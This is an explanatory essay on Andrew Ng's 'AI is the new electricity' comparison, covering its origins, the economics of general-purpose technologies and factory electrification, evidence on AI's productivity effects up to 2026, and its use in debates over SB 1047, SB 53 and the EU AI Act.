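# "AI is the new electricity": Andrew Ng's comparison, its use in economics and policy, and its critics

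## What Ng said, and what a general-purpose technology is

The slogan "AI is the new electricity" compares artificial intelligence with the electric power that spread through factories, farms and homes about a century ago. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made it famous, mainly through a talk at Stanford University's business school on 25 January 2017. Executives, economists and officials have since used it to argue that AI will raise economic growth, that countries should hurry to adopt it, and that governments should regulate AI products instead of the underlying technology.

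Ng led Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research project, in 2011 and 2012. He also founded the online-course company Coursera with Daphne Koller in 2012. He became chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu in May 2014, according to the career summary in *Andrew Ng, chief scientist, Chinese search giant Baidu* (2016).

### The Stanford talk

Ng was speaking to a class of mid-career managers, and he mostly gave them practical advice about running AI projects. The electricity comparison takes up only a few minutes of the transcript, The Singju Post's *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity*. Ng said that the United States began to electrify about a hundred years earlier. Electric power replaced steam in manufacturing, he said, and changed transport, farming (his example was refrigeration) and health care. He thought AI could now bring about an equally large change.

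He then described how far AI had changed each industry. He said it had already transformed information technology. At Baidu it ran web search and advertising, helped decide who got a consumer loan, and routed the drivers who delivered takeaway food. Financial technology was well on its way, logistics was about halfway, and health care was at the very beginning. Self-driving cars would take a little longer. Ng said he struggled to name any major industry that AI would not change over the next several years, and that he and his friends made a game of looking for one. His best candidate was hairdressing, although a robotics professor in one audience had told him that a robot could cut his hair, if not most people's.

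Ng's comparison is weak as an argument from history. He gave no figures for what electrification did or how long it took, and most of his evidence about AI came from his own company. His case depends mainly on a narrower claim about what AI could already do and how many businesses had a use for it.

Ng mostly used "AI" to mean supervised learning, in which a program learns to map an input, A, to an output, B, from a large collection of examples that contain both. He said that almost all the money AI was making at the time came from this technique. A program trained on enough emails that people have marked as spam or not spam will learn to sort new ones. The same method can turn an audio clip into a transcript, a photograph into the name of the object in it, or an English sentence into French. Perhaps the most lucrative use was in advertising, where A is information about a user and an advert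 and B is whether the user will click.

Ng explained neural networks using house prices. In the simplest version, a single artificial "neuron" fits a straight line that predicts price from floor area. A neural network connects many such units. One might combine floor area and the number of bedrooms to estimate the family size a house can hold, others might use the postcode to estimate how walkable the area is or how good its schools are, and a last unit turns these estimates into a price. The developer doesn't have to specify that family size or schools matter. The developer supplies only the inputs and the final prices, and training determines what the units in between compute. Ng said this had started to work so well because large networks on fast chips kept improving with more data, whereas older methods stopped improving after a certain amount. Baidu had trained its speech system on 50,000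 hours of audio and its face-recognition system on 200 million images.

Ng's rule of thumb for product managers was that AI can probably automate, now or soon, any task a typical person can do with at most one second of thought. He called the rule imperfect. He also expected AI to progress fastest on tasks people already do, because those tasks are known to be possible, people can supply examples to learn from, and an expert can explain what the program missed when it makes a mistake. He thought longer jobs could be automated if engineers could build them out of short ones. *AI is the New Electricity* (2017), a transcript of his remarks at a technology conference, gives the example of a security guard watching a video feed, whose work Ng described as many one-second judgements in a row.

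The rule was soon out of date. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. When asked at Stanford about AI as an inventor, Ng said he saw no clear path to AI inventing complicated new systems with many parts.

### What worried Ng, and what did not

When his host asked what scared him about AI, Ng said job displacement, a subject so important that he was tempted to talk about nothing else. If AI improves fastest at what people can already do, it will compete directly with them for work. Ng said that many leaders in machine learning were running projects aimed at particular jobs, and that the people in those jobs did not know. He advised against planning a forty-year career in radiology. He proposed a safety net that pays the unemployed to study,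 and a new education system on the scale of the one the United States built after machines took over much of farm work. He also mentioned biased search results as a smaller problem.

Ng had much less patience with the fear that AI might take over or kill people. He said worrying about killer robots today was a little like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because we have not landed there yet and so have no productive way to work on the problem. He saw no clear path to sentient AI and thought the breakthrough might take decades, or hundreds or thousands of years. He accused a small group of people of having a financial interest in the fear, since alarm attracted funding and the funded research produced more alarm. He thought it would be fine for ten people in the country to work on the question, but that the existing investment was far too much. He also said the talk of evil AI served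 to "whitewash" the more serious matter of jobs.

Ng had already expressed these settled views in public. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he dismissed fears of killer robots and warned about employment at a conference in March 2016. The weak point in his argument is that it ties danger to sentience. Ng set the whole subject aside because he saw no route to conscious machines. He did not ask whether a system with no inner life could still do serious damage while carrying out a goal, though this question mattered little for systems like spam filters.

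### Where the phrase came from

Ng told the Stanford audience that "we" had been making the analogy for over half a year, which would put its start in the first half or middle of 2016. The magazine record is consistent with this. *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (Parloff, 2016), a *Fortune* cover story from 28 September, quoted Ng as saying "AI is the new electricity", together with nearly the same sentence about industry after industry that he used at Stanford four months later. Ng offered it there as a better comparison than the internet. Within two weeks, Jeremy Howard of the teaching group fast.ai published *New Electricity* (Howard, 2016), which drew on the *Fortune* story to argue that deep learning would change more than the internet had. In the first days of January 2017, at a dinner for executives in Las Vegas, Ng was already using the slogan, the haircut joke and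 the line about Mars (Fortune, 2017). He also called lighting electricity's "first killer app" and urged companies to appoint a chief AI officer.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, made the comparison before Ng, in *A New Kind of Mind* (Kelly 2010), a short essay on what might "change everything". Kelly imagined people putting a cheap, low-level machine intelligence wherever they now put electricity, in vending machines, shoes and tax returns, and expected the result to be hundreds of times more disruptive than electrification. Kelly's *Wired* essay of October 2014 was calmer. It described AI as a utility that people would buy in whatever quantity they needed, "supremely boring" even as it changed the world economy, and predicted that "Everything that we formerly electrified we will now cognitize." The same essay credits Ng and a Stanford team with discovering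 in 2009 that graphics chips could run neural networks in parallel, but it is unclear whether Ng took the comparison from Kelly. Ng put the idea in a shorter sentence and had the standing of someone who built the systems.

He left Baidu soon after the talk; *Baidu AI Leader Andrew Ng Resigns* (Crowe, 2017) reported the announcement on 22 March. He later gave a lecture with the same title as the Stanford event as head of his next company, Deeplearning.ai, according to MIT CSAIL's notice, *Andrew Ng*.

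A year later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called AI "more profound than electricity or fire", as CNN's *Google CEO* (2018) reported. Android Authority's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says artificial intelligence is like fire* (2018) summed up an interview he had given a few days earlier as describing AI as useful but dangerous. He was still making the comparison on American television in April 2023, and this time, Fortune (2023) reported, he gave a reason, which was that AI "gets to the essence of what intelligence is" and would one day be far more capable than anything people had seen before. Ng's point was that AI resembles electricity in how it spreads through an economy, whereas Pichai ranked AI above electricity because of a way in which the two differ.

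### The economists' version

Ng was describing what economists had long called a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) set out the idea in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. Electricity is a standard example. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, used American data to measure how well it fits each part of the definition.

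Electricity's wide use is the easiest part to see. In 1894 electric motors supplied about one per cent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing sector. Adoption was very rapid between 1899 and 1919 and levelled off around 1929. By then nearly 70 per cent of households had a connection, and electric motors supplied almost as large a share of the median manufacturing sector's horsepower. All fifteen sectors in the data, from printing to rubber, adopted electricity, and the heaviest users in 1890 were still among the leaders four decades later.

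Continuing improvement should lower a technology's cost. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that the price of electricity fell about tenfold relative to consumer prices over the twentieth century. They point out that this understates the progress, because the price of a kilowatt-hour doesn't reflect improvements in the efficiency of motors.

The remaining property, innovational complementarity, is central to the theory. Progress in the general-purpose technology makes research and invention more productive in the industries that use it, and their inventions make it more worthwhile to improve and extend the technology. Household electricity is an example. Wiring a neighbourhood was expensive, and for years a connection offered most families too little to justify the cost. After about 1915 small electric motors spread, manufacturers began to invent appliances around them, and a connection became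 worth paying for. Each new customer then made it more profitable to run cables to the rest of the street. Jovanovic and Rousseau used patents per head as a rough measure of invention in the whole economy and found that they surged between 1900 and 1930. Patent counts also respond to changes in the law, so they checked trademarks, which moved in much the same way.

Most technologies have all three properties to some degree, as Jovanovic and Rousseau say, so there is no sharp line between general-purpose technologies and others. A technology can also be stronger in one property than in another. When Jovanovic and Rousseau compared electricity with computers, they found that electricity had spread more evenly across industries, while computer prices had fallen by a factor of 10,000 and patents had surged more in the computer era. Calling AI a general-purpose technology therefore doesn't establish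 how large its effects will be or when they will arrive, and the benefits of electrifying factories took decades to appear.

Each property has a rough counterpart in Ng's talk. The hairdressing game illustrates wide use, and the networks that kept getting better with more data illustrate improvement. On complementarity, Ng told the managers that they could not simply download an AI package and apply it to their problem. Someone had to work out where in the business it fitted, and he thought people able to do this were the scarcest resource in the field. He also described a feedback loop in which a good product attracts users, users generate data, and the data improve the product. But this loop runs inside one company, and Ng recommended it as a barrier against competitors. The household loop ran between power companies, appliance makers and their customers, and all of them gained. Whether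 AI's benefits spread as electricity's did depends partly on which loop proves stronger.

### Three claims in one sentence

Most people who repeat the slogan are predicting that AI will reach nearly every industry and bring economic gains on the scale of those from electrification. Ng argued for this claim in 2017, and it can be tested against adoption rates and productivity figures.

Others use the comparison as advice about regulation. They argue that nobody passes a single law for everything that contains an electric motor, so lawmakers should regulate particular uses of AI and leave the general technology alone. Ng made a similar argument to the US Senate in 2023. This advice could be bad even if the economic forecast is correct, because whether to regulate a technology at its source depends on where its dangers arise, not on how much it contributes to growth.

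Both rest on a picture of AI as something people use. Current in a wire does nothing until someone connects a device, and the device does what its designer built it to do. Wladawsky-Berger (2014), a technology executive writing soon after Kelly's *Wired* essay, wrote that AI might be the next in a line of tools that includes electricity, cars and the internet, or it might be radically different from all of them because it embodies something like intelligence. He firmly favored the first view and said Kelly did too. Ng also saw AI as a tool, and in May 2017 he advised people to think of its near-term impact as "automation on steroids" and not as sentience. That picture was accurate for the systems he had in mind, such as a spam filter that takes in an email, outputs a one or a zero, and stops.

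## Does AI affect the economy as electricity did?

If AI spreads through the economy as electricity did, its largest gains could arrive decades after the first useful products. American manufacturers probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883, but factory productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which he wrote when companies had bought many computers but economists could find little return on them. He argued that electric power brought only modest benefits until manufacturers rebuilt their factories around it.

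### How factories electrified

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how steam-powered factories worked. One engine turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room.

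Manufacturers began by replacing only the engine. They installed one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500, both from the basement, close to the engines they had replaced. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. Owners who made this switch were often disappointed with the savings, given what it cost them, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

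Engineers then divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. This arrangement wasted less power on friction and idle shafting, and it suited owners who wanted to add motors to their existing equipment. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that the arrangement remained popular until the 1920s.

The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a lighter, single-storey building, and managers could arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without shutting down the rest. Materials moved faster, so the same workers and equipment produced more, which mattered more than the savings on fuel.

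According to David and Wright, electricity supplied just over 50 per cent of the power used in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 per cent a year. Over the next ten years it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, with faster growth in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Half of factory power was already electric when this surge began, so the spread of electric motors was a poor guide to their benefit.

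Much of the delay occurred because the old factories still worked, and an owner would have lost money by scrapping a sound building and working shafts. But David and Wright also attribute the later productivity gains to causes that had little to do with motors. Regional power companies cut their prices substantially in real terms from about 1914 to 1917. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade before, which led firms to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. Investment in new plant was also high.

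The forty-year wait was a single episode that depended partly on immigration law and the price of power, so AI need not follow the same timetable. A firm can also start using AI over the internet without waiting for a building to wear out. It mostly has to replace procedures, software and job descriptions. Some of these are much cheaper to scrap than a mill, but others, such as a hospital's rules on who may sign a prescription, could last longer than a mill would.

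### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning work takes time, and official statistics mostly do not count that time as investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out how this affects measured productivity in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021).

A firm makes 100 units in 100 hours, or 1.00 unit per hour. It buys an AI system and moves 10 of those hours to redesigning its work around it. The other 90 hours produce 90 units. Statisticians still count 100 paid hours, so measured output per hour falls to 0.90. The firm is no worse at making its product, but the 10 hours it spent creating a better way of working don't show up as output. If statisticians valued the redesign at the 10 units the firm gave up for it, output would still be 100 units and productivity 1.00.

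When the redesign is finished, the firm puts all 100 hours back into production and makes 115 units, so measured output per hour rises to 1.15. Part of that gain is a return on the earlier redesign, like the return a firm expects on a machine it buys. But statisticians never recorded the redesign as an asset, so when they calculate how efficiently the firm uses its labour and capital, they count the whole gain as higher efficiency. Their figures therefore understate productivity growth early on and overstate it later. On a chart, the line dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

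Over the two periods, the firm has made 205 units in 200 hours, barely more than if it had changed nothing. Whether the project was worthwhile depends on how long the firm can keep making 115 units per period.

The theory explains how a good investment can look like a bad one, but it is not evidence that AI is a good investment. A firm that spent the 10 hours on a useless project would also record 0.90. Anyone who cites the J-curve to explain weak productivity figures needs separate evidence that firms are redesigning their work and that the new arrangements produce more.

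### Is AI a general-purpose technology?

Economists apply the J-curve to general-purpose technologies, and they disagree about whether AI is one. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), an economist at Wake Forest University, argues in the essay *AI and the Economy* that AI meets all three parts of the usual definition: it is used in nearly every sector, it keeps improving as computing power, algorithms and data grow, and it makes new inventions possible in fields such as medicine and finance. The essay offers no measurements for any of the three, so it is more useful as a statement of the common view than as a test of it.

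The computer scientists Anna Rogers and Sasha Luccioni had already questioned that view for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in a paper they first circulated in 2023. The paper, *Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2024), used a stricter definition from the economists Richard Lipsey and Kenneth Carlaw, under which a general-purpose technology must be a single recognisable technology, come into wide use across the economy, have many different uses, and create many spillovers, meaning effects on other technologies and industries. Lipsey and Carlaw's list has 24 entries, including the wheel, the printing press and electricity.

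Rogers and Luccioni doubted that language models met any of the four conditions. They argued that researchers had no agreed definition of a large language model, so the models were hard to class as one technology. Most economic activity did not involve the models, which depended on scarce chips and specialised staff and worked best on material similar to their training data. They thought it was too early to judge spillovers. They attributed ChatGPT's sudden popularity mainly to its simple interface, since programmers had been able to use earlier models for some time.

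Their doubts about use and spillovers were reasonable in 2023 but are much weaker now. Businesses in many industries use language models, and newer models write software and prove theorems. AI still depends on chips and specialised staff. It is also still hard to call AI a single technology, although a strict reader could say the same of electricity, which came as generators, cables, lamps and motors.

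In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes* (2021), Simone Vannuccini and Ekaterina Prytkova argue that calling AI a general-purpose technology is premature and will probably prove wrong. They divide AI into algorithms, computing power, data and the setting in which a program acts, and point out that each has its own suppliers, business models and rules. They prefer to call AI a "large technical system", a term for infrastructure made of many interdependent parts. Such a system grows by linking more parts together, whereas a general-purpose technology spreads as a single component used in many products.

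Part of Vannuccini and Prytkova's argument depended on the AI of 2021. They described neural networks as tied to particular tasks, so that a program for recognising images could not also translate, but a single current model can do both and write code. Their point about infrastructure holds up better, because the leading developers now need enormous amounts of computing power. But electricity was also a system. David and Wright trace the fall in power prices to large central stations, longer transmission lines, holding companies that ran regional networks, and political changes that freed utilities from control by town governments. If Vannuccini and Prytkova are right, the economists' label fits AI badly, but Ng's comparison with electricity still holds.

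David and Wright worried in 1999 that lists of general-purpose technologies had grown so long that "the concept may be getting out of hand". Figures on how far AI has spread and how it has affected output are more informative than whether it is classed as a general-purpose technology.

### The evidence from 2026

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60 per cent. Early use of electric motors was similarly uneven. In 1889, by Devine's figures, printing and publishing had over a quarter of the electric motor capacity in American manufacturing. Electric motors made up only about a quarter of one per cent of factories' power capacity that year, six years after the first motor. AI appears to be spreading much faster than electric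 motors did.

The two measures are not equivalent, however. Horsepower shows how much work motors did, while a count of businesses gives equal weight to a firm where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot and a firm that has rebuilt its operations around AI. Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021), in *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, write that AI's reach is particularly hard to measure because developers can embed it in many other technologies. Some firms may therefore use AI without reporting it.

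Official US productivity figures show no surge like that of the 1920s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) reports that output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, an increase at the low end of the range for the previous two years. David and Wright found that output per hour in manufacturing grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1899 to 1914 and 5.1 per cent a year in the 1920s. The 2026 figure would fit a delay like the one before factories reorganised around electricity, but it would fit equally well if AI had little effect, because the official measure divides all output by all hours and does not isolate AI's contribution.

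Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied software, measuring activity at successive stages between writing a program and getting it to users. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. This is the closest of the three findings to the early electric factory, where a new motor turned the old shafts. Programmers write code faster, but someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and find customers.

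The resemblance to factories could still mislead. Software will have followed the same path if companies reorganise and releases catch up with the pace of coding. But if downloads stay flat, people may not want much more software, and reorganising software firms will not change that.

AI is also changing faster than the electric motor did. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes evidence in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that recent models materially speed up software developers, whereas models from early 2025 had slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR warned that its trial method has limits, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, a study of AI at work can go out of date before the firms it covers have had time to reorganise.

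### AI that improves AI

The main economic objection to the comparison is that AI can do research, including research that improves AI. When electricity spread, demand from households with new appliances helped pay for better power supplies, but people had to design them. If AI does a growing share of the work of improving AI, progress could accelerate in a way that electrification never did.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes this as a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort and produces still more capable AI. Davidson's key question is whether the loop would keep accelerating even if computing power stayed fixed. It would do so only if each improvement added enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Davidson took METR's November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic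 as moderate evidence that the loop would meet this condition.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, provides some direct evidence on the first part of the loop. It examines how the company's researchers use coding agents, programs that carry out programming work over many steps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent without human help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

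These are a company's estimates for work its own staff gave to agents. That work may be easier to hand over than the rest of their research, and completing a task doesn't necessarily bring a discovery closer. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI itself says "humans are still central to AI development".

A second set of figures concerns the models that the research produces. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, used OpenAI's data on 13 of its models. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI tested each model on the same sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of training. For each small piece of text, the model assigns a probability to the piece that actually comes next. The loss is the average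 of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

Here N is the number of pieces and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct piece i. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the correct piece a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. METR fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast.

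That is a striking acceleration, but it doesn't prove that AI was the cause. The pseudonymous critic gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used its accumulated computing power in a series of larger training runs. Such a backlog would produce a fast but temporary improvement, whereas a research loop should keep the pace high after the backlog has gone. Data from 2027 should therefore help to separate the two explanations.

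Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write working code. In December METR hypothesized that two broader indices of AI ability had not shown the same break because models differ in how well they use a longer output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, had also concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

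Reinforcement learning may explain some of the earlier acceleration too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI's progress on one index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the reason. Anthropic's progress sped up by about as much in late 2025, perhaps because it benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later. The evidence that AI is improving faster is strong, but it is still unclear how much of the improvement comes from AI doing research.

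Even if AI sped up a large share of the work, the rest would limit the overall gain. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes half of the work ten times faster. That half now takes 5 days and the other half still takes 50, so the project takes 55 days, about 1.8 times as fast. If AI did its half instantly, the project would still take 50 days. AI research has such slow steps, because large experiments need scarce chips and time to run. The wider economy has many more. A new drug needs trials in patients, a new power station needs a site and a builder, and a redesigned hospital needs staff who know how to work in it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also expect such steps to keep the economic effects gradual.

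However, the limit rises as AI takes on more of the work. If AI could speed up 90 per cent of the project instead of half, the greatest possible gain would be tenfold instead of twofold. OpenAI's figures for four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so a list of what AI cannot do in research will probably need frequent revision. Trials and construction will probably change more slowly, because patients take time to respond to treatment and concrete takes time to set. The history of electrification is therefore a better guide to hospitals and factories than to software or AI research, where far less of the work depends on slow physical processes.

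## From electric motors to AI law: how the comparison is used in policy

Ng's advice to lawmakers depends on whether a regulator can spot the danger in AI itself or only in the products people make from it. He made this argument most fully in December 2023, in a statement for one of the US Senate's AI Insight Forums, a series of closed meetings between senators and people from the field.

### The motor and the blender

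*Written Statement of Andrew Ng* calls AI a general-purpose technology like electricity and the internet, and asks the senators to distinguish technology from application. Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor was a technology, while a blender containing that motor is an application, as is an electric car. Motors have so many uses that a regulator can't tell from the motor alone what to guard against, but can work out how a blender might hurt someone.

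In AI, Ng distinguished technology from applications by whether a model has been given a purpose. A model that users can't access, and that engineers are only experimenting on in a company's data centre, is technology, "essentially a piece of math". It becomes an application when engineers build it into something like a program for medical diagnosis. Ng wanted the law to regulate applications, by requiring medical devices and self-driving cars to be safe and loan software not to discriminate. He called regulating the technology "ill-advised".

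Ng next criticized an executive order that President Biden had signed a few weeks earlier. It required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a rule known as a compute threshold. Ng compared this to regulating motors by horsepower. A 100-horsepower motor suits an electric car and a 2-horsepower motor suits a powerful blender. He conceded that the larger motor can do more damage, but said either could drive a dangerous medical device, run machinery in a bioweapons lab or power an armed drone. Similarly, AI models, small or large, can give bad medical advice, produce disinformation or control a weapon. He concluded that size is a poor measure of risk for both motors and models.

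The examples show only that a rule limited to large motors would miss some dangerous devices. They don't show that size is useless for judging danger, and Ng had already granted that it is of some use. How useful it is for AI depends on the harm. A small model may well give worse medical advice than a large one because it contains less medical knowledge. But a more capable model is more dangerous when used to find weaknesses in a bank's software, and developers have mostly made models more capable by training them with more computation.

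Ng was not asking Congress to leave AI alone. He proposed stricter rules for riskier applications and for those with more users, much as American workplace-safety rules ask more of large employers than of small ones. A chat service with 100 million users can spread far more misinformation than a research project with 100, and its owner can better afford lawyers. He also wanted government agencies, academics and journalists to be able to get information from the largest platforms. The public had learned about social media's problems through whistleblowers, reporters and luck, he wrote, and even YouTube's own staff had not broadly understood that a recommendation system tuned to hold people's attention was amplifying hateful content. He asked for money, too, so that agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology could write out disaster scenarios step by step and estimate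 the odds of each step. (His own illustration put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a century at one in ten million.)

Reach is a sensible measure for misinformation, which does more damage the more people see it, but it works badly for hacking. In April 2026 the heads of Canadian banks met regulators to discuss Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too powerful to release to the public, according to a photo caption in Noovo Info's *Les patrons américains de l’IA défendent une technologie incontournable au G20* (2026). A model that the public can't use would come near the bottom of a ranking by number of users. Ng had allowed for part of this problem. He thought AI that finds security flaws would generally favour defenders, who can patch them, but he made an exception for a hostile state attacking a regional bank whose tools are weaker. He didn't say how a regulator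 who waits for an application to appear would learn in time that such a tool existed.

### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024 Ng used the motor comparison in the debate over Senate Bill 1047, which the California legislature was considering. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that it also covered some modified versions, if another company had spent $10 million or more on the changes. According to Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, the bill aimed to stop people using such models for "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It would have made developers liable in some circumstances and required them to be able to shut down the models they controlled.

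Ng attacked the liability in a letter to his readers, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, which imagined a law that made motor manufacturers responsible for anything anyone did with a motor. They would go out of business, he wrote, or make motors too small to be useful. The country might lose its guided bombs, but it would also lose dialysis machines. His TIME essay, *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024), added the example of a pencil maker, who can't guarantee that nobody will write something illegal. Ng worried most about open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and change. He argued that these models help academics find and fix safety problems, and that some large companies were lobbying for rules that would burden free competitors.

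He had good examples of the alternative. The US Senate had just passed a bill letting victims sue over sexual deepfakes, and the Federal Trade Commission had acted against fake reviews. In both cases the harm comes from what someone does with the technology, and a law can forbid that use regardless of how the model works.

The analogy with motor makers fits SB 1047 less well. By the time Ng's essay appeared, the bill required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, not to guarantee that none would happen, and ordinary manufacturers already have a duty of care. Ng pointed out in his letter that no one knew how to stop people from stripping the safety training out of an open model, and that users could trick even closed models into harmful answers. He took this as a reason not to blame the developer, but it also weakens his case. If nobody can reliably make a model safe after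 its release, the best time to find out what it can do is before release, when only the developer has it.

The State Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Part of his reasoning was close to Ng's. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones. This is Ng's horsepower point, but it is also a reason to examine more models, which Ng didn't want.

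Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers above it with annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report dangers. It drops the earlier bill's requirement to build in a shutdown. The law requires something like the transparency Ng had recommended, but from the companies that train the models, whereas he had wanted it from platforms with many users.

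### Regulating electricity at the source

Governments do regulate electricity before it reaches an appliance. In the United States, federal regulators license nuclear power stations and enforce reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. Building codes set rules for wiring, whatever the owner later plugs in. The motor is also a poor example of an unregulated technology, because since 1997 American manufacturers of many common industrial motors have had to meet minimum energy-efficiency standards, which depend partly on the motor's horsepower.

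These rules deal with dangers and costs that arise upstream, such as reactor accidents, blackouts, fires in the wall and wasted power. They don't make a power company responsible for what a customer does with a drill. So Ng is right that electricity law mostly leaves misuse to product rules and criminal law. But the history doesn't support a general principle of regulating only applications, because lawmakers put rules wherever a hazard arose. Facts about motors can't settle whether AI models have hazards of their own before anyone builds a product.

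A compute threshold is one way of looking for such hazards. Engineers usually estimate the computation needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of pieces of text it trains on. For each piece, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the model. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces of text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly an eighth of the Californian threshold.

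This number is useful because a developer knows it before training begins. A count of users exists only after release, and nobody can list a model's abilities until someone has tested it. A regulator can therefore use a threshold to choose which few models to test, without claiming that every model above it is dangerous or every model below it is safe. Ng's example of the 2-horsepower motor doesn't rule out this use, since a filter can be useful even if it misses some dangerous models.

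A training-compute threshold is a crude filter, though, and it becomes less reliable over time. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, and a model can also improve without extra training by reasoning for longer when it answers. Small specialised models can also fall below the threshold. Biden's order tried to address one kind by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A fixed threshold needs regular revision and some way of catching the exceptions.

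### Both levels in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has both. Ng mentioned the draft in his statement as an attempt at tiers of risk, and negotiators agreed on its main terms that same month. The Act has rules for particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants or judges creditworthiness. It has separate rules for general-purpose models. If a developer trains one with more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that it carries "systemic risk", and the developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. My hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters would

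 fall just inside this rule. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add models below the line on other grounds, including how many business customers and registered users they have. Ng's measure, reach, thus sits in the law beside the one he rejected.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on models. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its access to the European market, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026).

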